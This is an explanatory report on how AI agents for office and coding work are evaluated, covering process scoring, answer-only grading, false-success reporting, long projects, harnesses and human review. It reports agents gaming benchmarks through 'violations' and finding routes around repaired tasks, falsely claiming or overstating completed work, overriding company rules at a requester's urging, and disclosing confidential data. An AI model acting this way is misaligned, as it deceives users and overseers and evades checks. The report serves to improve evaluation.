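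Excluding passes that involved a violation can reverse a ranking. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 passed 52 of 70 tasks and Fable 5.1 passed 36. But 39 of Fable 5's passes involved a violation, compared with 4 of Fable 5.1's, which leaves 13 passes for Fable 5 and 32 for Fable 5.1. The 39 excluded passes don't show whether Fable 5 could have solved those tasks honestly, so 13 is not necessarily the most it could solve.

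Language models made these judgements too. A second model challenged each verdict, and a third decided disputes. To check the verdicts, two of the researchers independently labeled 39 runs and agreed on 31. The models' verdicts matched theirs on all 31, which is encouraging, but the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed are presumably the hard ones.

Luo and colleagues recommend repairing a benchmark in stages. The maintainers first find the weakness that allowed a violation and make the smallest change that closes it. They then replay the recorded run to confirm that it no longer works, and check that an honest solution still passes. Finally, they have agents make new attempts at the repaired task and audit any new passes by the same standard.

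The last stage matters because agents may find a way around the repair. In one of three case studies, replaying the old run suggested that the problem was gone, but one of seven fresh attempts reached the same protected information by a different route. After a second repair, no attempt reached it. In another case, the repaired task was much harder, and only Fable 5 solved it, in one of three attempts. Three cases are too few to show how often such repairs succeed.

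### Scoring the process without prescribing a path

To see how an agent reached a result, an evaluator has to look at the trajectory. As the quiet-room booking showed, requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls would reject good work. But most office rules only require a step, forbid one, or require one step to come before another.

Suppose the company requires its agents to open the signed agreement before changing the register and forbids them from contacting the supplier. Three agents complete the contract task and leave identical records.

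| Agent | Steps in order | Process verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Opens the agreement, edits the Word file, updates the register, routes the case | Pass |
| B | Searches the register, opens the agreement, updates the register, checks the new entry, edits the Word file, routes the case | Pass |
| C | Updates the register, edits the Word file, opens the agreement, routes the case | Fail |

Agents A and B took quite different routes, and neither broke a rule. Agent C changed the register before it could have known whether the supplier had signed. The supplier had signed, so the register was correct by luck, but a state check can't detect that.

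ToolSandbox, a benchmark that Apple researchers released in 2024, scores runs against events that its task authors define. Milestones are events that must happen during a run, and minefields are events that must not. Some milestones have to come before others, but the agent can take any other steps in between. A run that hits a minefield scores zero.

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar rules to regulated customer service and scores the process separately from the outcome. Its 120 tasks cover banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In one banking task, a customer reports an error by phone to a bank that requires written confirmation. US regulations require the bank to tell the customer this and give the address for the confirmation. Two agents could file identical disputes, but an agent that didn't give the customer this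 information would fail the process check.

A program checks the order of events, the agent's permissions, and whether the submitted details match those the customer approved. A model judge decides whether the agent's messages, whatever their wording, conveyed what the regulations require. In the banking task, the agent can explain the requirement at any point before it asks the customer to approve the dispute.

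Seven models each attempted every task once. Of the 840 runs, 582 (69%) reached the right outcome, but only 116 (14%) also passed the process check. Yu and colleagues call the other 466 "false passes", which make up 80% of the runs with the right outcome. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each reached the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, but GLM passed both checks in 22% of its runs and DeepSeek in 13%.

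Much of this result depends on the model judge. It alone rejected 329 of the 466 false passes, while the program's checks failed the other 137. If only the program's checks counted, the share of successful outcomes with a process failure would be 24% instead of 80%.

The judge does not seem to have been too strict. An expert reviewed 120 runs and found that 27 complied with the rules. The judge passed 33, including 10 that the expert had failed, and failed 4 that the expert had passed, so on balance it was slightly lenient. But Yu and colleagues had used the same runs to refine the judge, so it may do worse on other runs.

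The rules also need scrutiny. One of the most frequent failures was in insurance, where agents checked whether a caller had the authority to report a claim before reading a summary of the policy. The institution's own workflow required agents to read the summary first, but the cited regulations did not, so breaking this rule is not evidence of illegal conduct.

A single rule can also dominate a process score. In CXBench, the agent normally prepares a case and the software submits it after the customer approves. When GPT-5.4 could submit cases itself, the share of its runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Almost all of the drop came from checks that still penalized direct submission, even though the new setup allowed it. With those checks removed, 18.3% of the same runs passed.

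## When is the final answer the right thing to score?

Suppose a manager asks an agent which supplier contracts the company could end before 1 March. The agent has to read the register, find the notice periods and work out the dates, but it should leave the contracts and the register unchanged. The manager needs only a correct list. Checking only the records would pass any agent that changed nothing, including one that listed the wrong contracts.

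When the user needs nothing beyond the reply, as with much analysis, advice and explanation, the reply is the work product and an evaluator should score it. Requiring a formatted Word report would also test file handling, which the user doesn't care about.

Answer tests are also easy to run when a question has one correct value. If the agent can only read the data, the evaluator doesn't have to restore anything between runs, so it can easily ask each question many times. Longer answers need a rubric and a judge, which make the tests more work to run.

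Answer tests also depend less on editing tools. Limiting tools and steps sharply lowered GPT-5.5's score in DocOps, but that drop is weak evidence of whether the model understood the documents. Reading tools still matter, as Hua and colleagues found when they changed how agents could open and search files.

### Questions about whole workbooks

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) collects 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, including construction, healthcare and finance. Each request comes with a complete workbook or data file, which the agent can study for up to an hour. A judge then grades only the final message, using 791 criteria across all tasks. The agent gets no credit for files it creates, which "separates comprehension from file production". The judge can open the workbook to verify a claim, but can't give credit for anything missing from the message.

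The requests are short, and 58 of them never use the word "tab" or "sheet", so the agent usually has to work out where to look. One asks for the location and number of a power cabinet that is labeled only in a diagram pasted onto a worksheet. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the number of a different cabinet, an error that better editing tools would not have prevented.

An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. *GDP.pdf* (2026) ranks models by the same rule on questions about professional PDF documents. Garre and colleagues ran 20 model configurations five times on each spreadsheet task. Gemini 4 Argon came first with an average pass rate of 38.3%, and the median was 19.3%. A later leaderboard on the page for *DAYJOB*, another Surge AI benchmark, lists Gemini 4 Neon first with 43.1%.

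Each task's author started from a workflow in which AI models had already failed, so these scores don't estimate performance on ordinary spreadsheet questions. Garre and colleagues give no human score, so it is unclear how often a professional would meet every criterion. They exclude attempts that ran out of time, which may raise slow agents' scores. Surge AI keeps 67 of the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking most of the rubrics.

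### Six correct entries and three missing ones

One of the three public tasks uses a workbook of leases. The user wants a table of every tenancy with either a rent discount about to end or a break clause that can still be used. A break clause allows a lease to end early. Nine tenancies qualify. Muse Spark 1.3 listed the six with discounts about to end but missed the three that qualify only through a break clause. Those three were on a separate sheet, where a filter hid one of them.

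Precision and recall apply to lists as well as to classifiers:

precision = correct entries listed / all entries listed = 6/6 = 100%

recall = correct entries listed / entries that belong on the list = 6/9 = 67%.

A user who checked each entry against the workbook would find no error. They would discover the missing tenancies only by searching the workbook again, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. The manager's list of contracts has the same weakness, and a missing contract could mean a missed deadline.

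Garre and colleagues therefore use two kinds of criteria for lists. Completeness criteria require a list to include every item that belongs, and exclusivity criteria forbid it from including anything else. Without exclusivity criteria, an agent could get full recall by listing every tenancy in the workbook. The rubrics for 39 of the 70 tasks contain both kinds.

All-or-nothing scoring also keeps an agent from earning points by saying very little. By Garre and colleagues' counts, an empty message would meet 263 of the 791 criteria (33%), because many criteria only forbid a particular error or apply only to items the agent includes. But every rubric also requires at least one fact or complete list, so an empty message never passes a task.

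### Correct answers from faulty queries

A correct answer doesn't prove that the agent did the work properly. *CRMArena* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 1,170 questions about the records of a fictional shoe company, which are loaded into Salesforce, a system for managing customer relationships. The agents search the records with database queries, but the grader checks only the answer they submit. For most questions, the answer is a record ID that must match exactly.

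In five of the nine task types, 30% of the questions have no answer. For example, a customer may ask about an order that doesn't exist. The correct reply is then "None", and the prompt tells agents to reply "None" whenever they find no matching record. An agent that searches for the wrong product name may also find nothing, so it can give the correct reply despite its faulty query.

Published results suggest that much of an agent's score can come from questions with no answer. GPT-4o, in a setup where it reasoned before each query, got 40 of the 130 order questions right (30.8%). It was right on all 39 questions that had no answer, so it found only one of the 91 real orders. Llama 3.1 70B scored 30.0% on questions about policy violations in one setup, the same as an agent that always replied "None" would have scored. All of its correct answers were on questions with no violation to find.

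These models are very old, but a newer agent could exploit the same weakness. As with τ-bench's idle agent, the remedy is to keep the unanswerable questions and report their results separately.

A faulty query can also give the correct answer to an answerable question. Suppose an analyst asks which month of 2023 had the most complaints about a shoe, and the agent accidentally searches only the first half of the year. If the answer is March, the agent will still be right. The error doesn't affect this answer, but the same query will give a wrong one for any shoe whose complaints peaked in the autumn. To predict how the agent will do on other data, the evaluator needs to inspect its queries.

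Evaluators can get more evidence by asking for it in the answer or by giving the judge the full run. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) includes a customer-records task in which answers must come with supporting data. *trajectory-judge* (2026) contrasts a judge that sees only the user's goal and the reply with one that sees every step and is told to fail a right answer reached the wrong way.

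### Duties that exist only in the message

Some parts of a job leave no trace in any file or record, even when other parts require changing one. If an agent looks up a customer's phone number and gives it to a stranger, the database stays the same, so the run would pass a check of the database's state.

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents decline requests for confidential information, using 480 requests for things like other customers' order details or unpublished pricing strategies. A model judge checked whether the agent refused or showed that it knew the information was confidential. The agents almost never did either unless their prompts told them to, and those prompts often made them worse at their other tasks. The rates may have changed since 2025, but testing whether an agent declines these requests still requires examining its reply.

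Asking a necessary question is another such duty. In part of CRMArena-Pro, simulated users reveal the details of a request gradually, and the agent has to ask for what is missing. Leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when they received the whole request at once and about 35% when they had to hold a conversation. The grader scored the final answers and not the questions, so we can't attribute the whole drop to agents failing to ask.

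An agent may also have to warn the user. The hotel guest who wants a quiet room needs to know that the request is not guaranteed, and ThinkingBox checks whether the agent's message says so with a single yes-or-no question.

Finally, an agent has to admit what it could not do or find. In 14 of the tasks in GDP.xlsx, the agent must point out that a figure in the request is wrong or that the file lacks the information to answer part of the request. An evaluator should check whether these admissions are true. In one task, GPT-6 Astra told the user that a workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification. Another tab contained that information and showed that only one of the two products Astra had recommended was cleared.

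AI companies have begun to test this kind of honesty separately. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores false claims of completion in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviors in its card for GPT-5.6.

### Scoring the message and the work separately

In many office tasks, the user needs both a correct result and an accurate message about it, so a grader that checks only one can miss errors. In an example from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), an agent put a $15.50 purchase through twice. The checks on its reply, its actions and their order all passed, but the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points when it should have been 155. Grading only the replies would have raised the pass rates of the four systems examined this way by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

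Checking only the records also causes errors. In *AgentFaultBench* (2026), which tests how agents recover from faulty tools, 318 of 1,879 completed runs (17%) ended in the correct state but failed the original task requirements. Some of these agents had skipped required lookups, so the final message was not the only problem.

An evaluator can record the two results in a table. The rows show whether the artifact is correct, and the columns show what the agent reports.

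| | Agent reports that the task is done | Agent reports that it is not done |
|---|---|---|
| **Artifact is correct** | **Confirmed success.** The mismatch harms no one, because there is none | **Underclaim.** The user wastes time repeating the work, and colleagues may have to deal with duplicates |
| **Artifact is wrong or missing** | **False success.** The user is misled, and anyone who relies on the record may act on an error | **Honest failure.** The user has to wait or do the work, but knows that it still needs doing |

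In the contract task, a false claim of success may harm a colleague who relies on the register and never spoke to the agent. If the agent underclaims, the user might route the case again, and two lawyers might review the same contract.

Some agents often finish the work but never report it, which is one kind of underclaim. In *Done, But Not Sure*, InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 runs in a simulated environment but failed to report it in 201 of them. It mostly kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in only four runs.

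To fill in the table, an evaluator should first have a grader score the files and records without seeing the agent's message, then compare the message with the grader's findings. A task with several parts is best classified part by part. If the agent edits the Word file and reports that it could not open the register, the file is a confirmed success and the register is an honest failure.

Some runs are hard to classify. An agent may run out of time before reporting anything, and *CodeActionBench* distinguishes a missing claim from a wrong one. Cautious wording can also be ambiguous. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that told a user the software "should start normally", although its test had not run the software's actual services. They counted the report as unfaithful because it ended with a firmer assurance than the evidence supported. Evaluators need to decide how to treat such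 wording before they see the results.

### What an average hides

Suppose an evaluator gives each run one point for correct work and one for an accurate report, then averages the two. A confirmed success scores 1 and a false success scores 0. Underclaims and honest failures both score 0.5, although the company has an updated register in one case and not in the other. If a is the share of confirmed successes and b is the share of false successes, the average over all runs is

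a + (1 − a − b)/2 = (1 + a − b)/2.

An agent can therefore offset each extra false success with one more confirmed success. The next table gives an invented example with 100 runs per agent.

| Agent | Confirmed success | Underclaim | False success | Honest failure | Work correct | Report accurate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 100% | 85% |
| B | 85 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
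| C | 70 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 85% | 85% | 85% |

All three agents average 85%, but only B ever tells a user that unfinished work is done. Reporting the two scores separately distinguishes A from the others. The evaluator can tell B from C only by counting how often each combination of the two scores occurs.

The average is even less useful if the message score rewards replies that sound complete, whether or not they are accurate. An agent that fails and falsely claims success would then get half the marks, while one that honestly reports failure might get none, so an agent could raise its score by claiming success every time it failed.

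Banerjee and colleagues avoid this trade-off by requiring every check to pass, so that "a persuasive reply cannot offset a missing transaction." If a pass requires both correct work and an accurate report, agent B passes 85% of its runs and the other two pass 70%. However, an honest failure and a false success both score zero under this rule. A company that can easily redo a failed task but can't tolerate an undetected error in its contract register may still prefer agent A, so it needs the number of false successes as well as the pass rate.

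## How far does an artifact score carry over to real work?

Suppose an agent completes the contract task in every test run and reports accurately on what it did. The company then wants it to manage all 400 supplier contracts, which means keeping the register current, chasing missing signatures, and handling colleagues' requests as they arrive. This job lasts much longer than the test and mixes several kinds of work. The company may also run the model in different software from the evaluator's, and its lawyers will judge the contracts by standards that no grader applied.

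### Long projects

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested agents on 32 everyday projects in a simulated world of 70 web applications. Each project is a set of linked subtasks, so an agent may need a figure it calculated or a file it made much earlier. A project can take thousands of steps. Programs check the final state and other graders mark the artifacts against rubrics, with an average of 195 criteria per project.

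The best model completed 31.5% of the subtasks in a minimal harness and 38.5% in a fuller one. No agent completed any of the 32 projects in full. With so few projects, an agent's true completion rate could still be as high as about 9%, but that is far below its rate on subtasks.

Chua also gave agents some of the subtasks on their own and scored them by the same criteria. The agents did substantially better on these than on the same subtasks inside a project, so stricter grading can't explain the drop.

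Long projects are difficult partly because each added step is another chance to fail. If every step has the same chance p of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

| Success per step | All of 5 steps | All of 20 steps | All of 100 steps |
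|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To complete 20 steps 95% of the time, the agent would have to get each one right about 99.7% of the time.

Real steps are not independent, though, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. An early mistake often spoils later steps. If the agent reads the wrong notice period, it will also calculate the wrong deadline and enter the wrong date in the calendar. These later errors lower the share of steps the agent gets right, but they don't change its chance of completing everything, because the run already failed at the first mistake.

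Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right if all the earlier ones were correct, and fails every step after a mistake. It completes 36% of its runs, but on average it gets only 61% of the steps right. Treating that 61% as the chance of success at each step, and multiplying it across all 20, would predict a completion rate of almost zero. A success rate for subtasks measured inside a project is therefore a poor predictor of how often an agent will finish the whole project.

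Failures can also cluster in a few hard projects, which makes complete success more common than the formula predicts. In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), agents built 17 web products through a series of feature requests. Another agent then worked through about 32 test plans per product in a browser, and a build passed only if every plan succeeded. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans. If failures were independent, a 98% pass rate would produce a fully working product in about 52% of builds (0.98³²), but the highest rate observed was 65%. This comparison is rough because the two maximums may come from different models.

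The length of a run can also change the chance of success on each step. *HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026) found that agents doing office tasks governed by long company handbooks lost details of the rules during long runs. But an agent with time to recheck its work may fix a mistake before it matters. Chua's comparison suggests that the harm from longer runs outweighs the benefit of rechecking, at least for the agents and projects in that test.

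Coding agents have similar trouble when they build on their own earlier work. In *Multi-step SWE*, Lin (2026) gave agents 69 chains of 5 to 15 software requests, with each request starting from the code the agent had written for the previous ones. The best model solved 18.5%. OpenHands, which makes a coding harness, reports that leading agents often score above 80% on isolated tasks, but that the best scored 38% on EvoClaw, where they have to keep extending the same software. Both top scores may soon be out of date. Over three releases of one model family, the share of working products on the public part of ViBench 2.0 rose from 3% to 53%.

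### A full workday

Employees usually have several jobs under way at once and have to notice which one needs attention. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 nine-hour workdays, each in a company with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 colleagues. The agent has routine duties and a project that spans several departments. Only the colleagues can complete some parts of the project, so the agent has to ask them in time and keep up with its other duties while it waits. New events during the day may change its priorities.

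A program checks the business outcomes, the timing and any prohibited actions. A workday counts as solved only if the agent fulfils every duty and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days (39 of 56) and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4% (31 of 56). Thirteen of the 18 models tested solved fewer than 20%.

Fable 5.2's result is good for a test that allows no omissions, but a company would still get a faulty day about three times in ten. If days were independent, the agent would complete a five-day week without a fault about 16% of the time. The score also treats a forgotten reply the same as a serious breach of the rules, so it doesn't show how serious the faulty days are. A company also can't assume that the agent would solve the same 39 days on a second attempt, since GPT-5.4's pass^20 on ThinkingBox-Bench was far below its average.

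All-or-nothing scores fall as the number of criteria grows, as they do with long rubrics, and a HandsOffBench project has about 195 criteria. Solving 70% of workdays is therefore consistent with completing no projects in HandsOffBench.

Tests often give an agent all the information it needs, whereas an employee may have to find out what the job is. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave coding agents 101 assignments in a simulated organization with 26 colleagues, each of whom had only part of the information. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests for the required changes but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 usually asked the right person first but learned only 64% of the requirements that colleagues knew, in part because agents did not follow up when colleagues put off answering a question.

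When Xuan gave two models the complete requirements at the start, their test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points but they completed no more of the assignments, so missing information was not the only obstacle. Agents also overstated their progress, and 31% of the requirements they reported as completed failed their tests.

An employee must also remember the company's rules when someone asks for an exception. Chen's 65 tasks come with handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, each with altered rules and thresholds so that an agent can't rely on a handbook it has seen before. The best of 30 model configurations passed 36.2% of its attempts. Some agents let a plausible request override the handbook, and others ran a required check and then acted against the result. In the contract job, an agent might confirm that a signature was missing and still update the register because the supplier said it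 was urgent.

An overall score can also hide weaknesses in one kind of work. On Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the best scores are 65% for finance, 46% for customer support and 43% for human resources, and a different model leads in each. A company that used the finance leader to answer support requests could be choosing the wrong model.

### The model and its harness

A benchmark score listed under a model's name does not depend on the model alone. *Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 practical tasks from a national computer exam in China. The tasks involve formatting Word documents, completing Excel workbooks, and building PowerPoint slides with animations. A program scores each finished file out of 100 and gives partial credit.

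In the simpler setup, the model received the instructions and pictures of the document, then wrote one Python program to do the job. It received no feedback on whether the program worked. In the other setup, a coding agent could run its programs, read the error messages, and try again for up to an hour. It could also operate Office directly through Microsoft's automation interface.

| Model | Score with one program | Programs that ran | Score as a coding agent | Agent programs that ran |
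|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.6% | 61.5% | 53.0% in Claude Code | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.2% | 56.8% | 68.8% in Codex | 99% |

The two models were statistically indistinguishable with one program, but GPT-5.5 scored nearly 16 points higher when both ran as coding agents. The coding-agent scores alone could therefore overstate its advantage at office work. GPT-5.5 may be better at using feedback, or Codex may be a better harness for these tasks. Lv and colleagues ran each model only in its own maker's harness, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

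Fixing crashes probably accounts for much of the gain from the coding agents. If every program in the simpler setup had run, and the ones that crashed had scored as well as the rest, Opus 4.7 would have reached about 60% and GPT-5.5 about 64%. These estimates are probably too high, because programs for difficult tasks are more likely to crash. Lv and colleagues also warn that the two setups differed in several ways, including feedback, time for repairs and access to Office.

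The effect of the harness also depended on the file type. Claude Code raised Opus 4.7's PowerPoint score from 24% to 51%, but its Word score only from 41.6% to 42.3%. Codex raised GPT-5.5's Word score from 30% to 57%. A company that wants an agent to edit contracts can't assume that an average improvement across Office applications will apply to Word.

A more capable harness can make the result worse. On 23 of the 200 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored lower in Codex than with one program, sometimes because it damaged a working document while making later repairs. In DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues tested four models with and without tools, and all four scored lower with them.

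Researchers can measure the effect of a harness by keeping the model fixed. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a design that splits a long job into subtasks. A manager writes the requirements for each subtask, an executor does the work in a fresh session, and an auditor inspects the result with read-only tools. With Qwen 3.7-Plus as the model, this design raised the score on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 69.7% to 77.2%.

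Differences between harnesses make it harder to compare models fairly. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, uses its own harness, Stirrup, for every model in a test of multi-step work in business systems. This removes one difference between the agents, but it may favor some models over others. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) found that proprietary models did better in their makers' own harnesses. A common harness lets testers compare models under the same conditions, but a company that plans to buy Codex or Claude Code needs results for that product.

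The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer models also had stronger harnesses, so the increase reflects improvements in both the models and the harnesses.

### Would the responsible person accept the work?

A contract could pass every automated check and the legal department might still send it back. The new clause might use different terms from the rest of the contract, or it might be so long-winded that a lawyer would rather rewrite it.

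Software is a useful comparison because open-source projects have maintainers who decide which changes to accept. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written patches and say whether they would merge them. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) All the patches had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written them.

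The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of them, so even good work often fails a second review. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted rate is 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average about 24 percentage points lower than their automated scores, compared with about 35 points without it. Even allowing for inconsistent reviews, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

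Some of the patches that maintainers rejected did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. To check whether maintainers were rejecting patches just over final details, METR also counted a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models still scored about half as high as they did on the automated tests.

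The models may still have been capable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer normally gets comments and revises the work. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the code quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may also be different for current agents. Still, a test score probably overstates the share of work that a company's staff can accept immediately.

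METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier study in which METR staff judged whether an agent's patches were ready to merge. They looked for missing tests and documentation as well as faulty code. Maintainers in the later study were asked to ignore missing tests, which made that study more lenient in that respect.

### Reviewers who miss errors

Human approval is a weak standard if the reviewer doesn't look closely. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, asked 20 regular users of AI agents to decide whether an agent had correctly completed tasks such as screening job applicants and sorting customer reviews. In every case, either the agent had made a mistake or its instructions did not match what the user needed.

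Participants who could see the agent's progress and results in an ordinary chat interface reached the right verdict in 7 of 23 sessions (30%). Participants who could also open a graph of the agent's steps, with the inputs and outputs of each step, were right in 15 of 23 other sessions (65%).

The researchers then used screen recordings to see how people had checked the work.

| What the participant did | Correct verdicts |
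|---|---|
| No observable check | 0 of 3 |
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 |
| Looked only at the graph | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at both without comparing them | 4 of 8 |
| Compared different sources, such as the instructions and the output | 17 of 23 |

Many participants checked that the output existed but not that it was correct. One assumed that the agent had done the job because there were three CVs in the folder and three entries in the final spreadsheet, but the agent had wrongly accepted a fictional location as being in Europe. Others did not read the results closely because there were too many entries.

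The table doesn't prove that comparing sources caused the better verdicts, since more careful people may have been more likely to compare them. The study also included no correct runs, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%. Part of the improvement with the graph could therefore come from participants being more suspicious. To test reviewers properly, an evaluator should mix correct work with faulty work and count both missed errors and false alarms.

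Some errors were hard to see even with the graph. In one task, the agent was supposed to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet, but it added all of them, including reviews that were already there. All five participants with only the chat interface missed the error, as did four of the six who had the graph. A simple program that checked for duplicate entries could have caught it.
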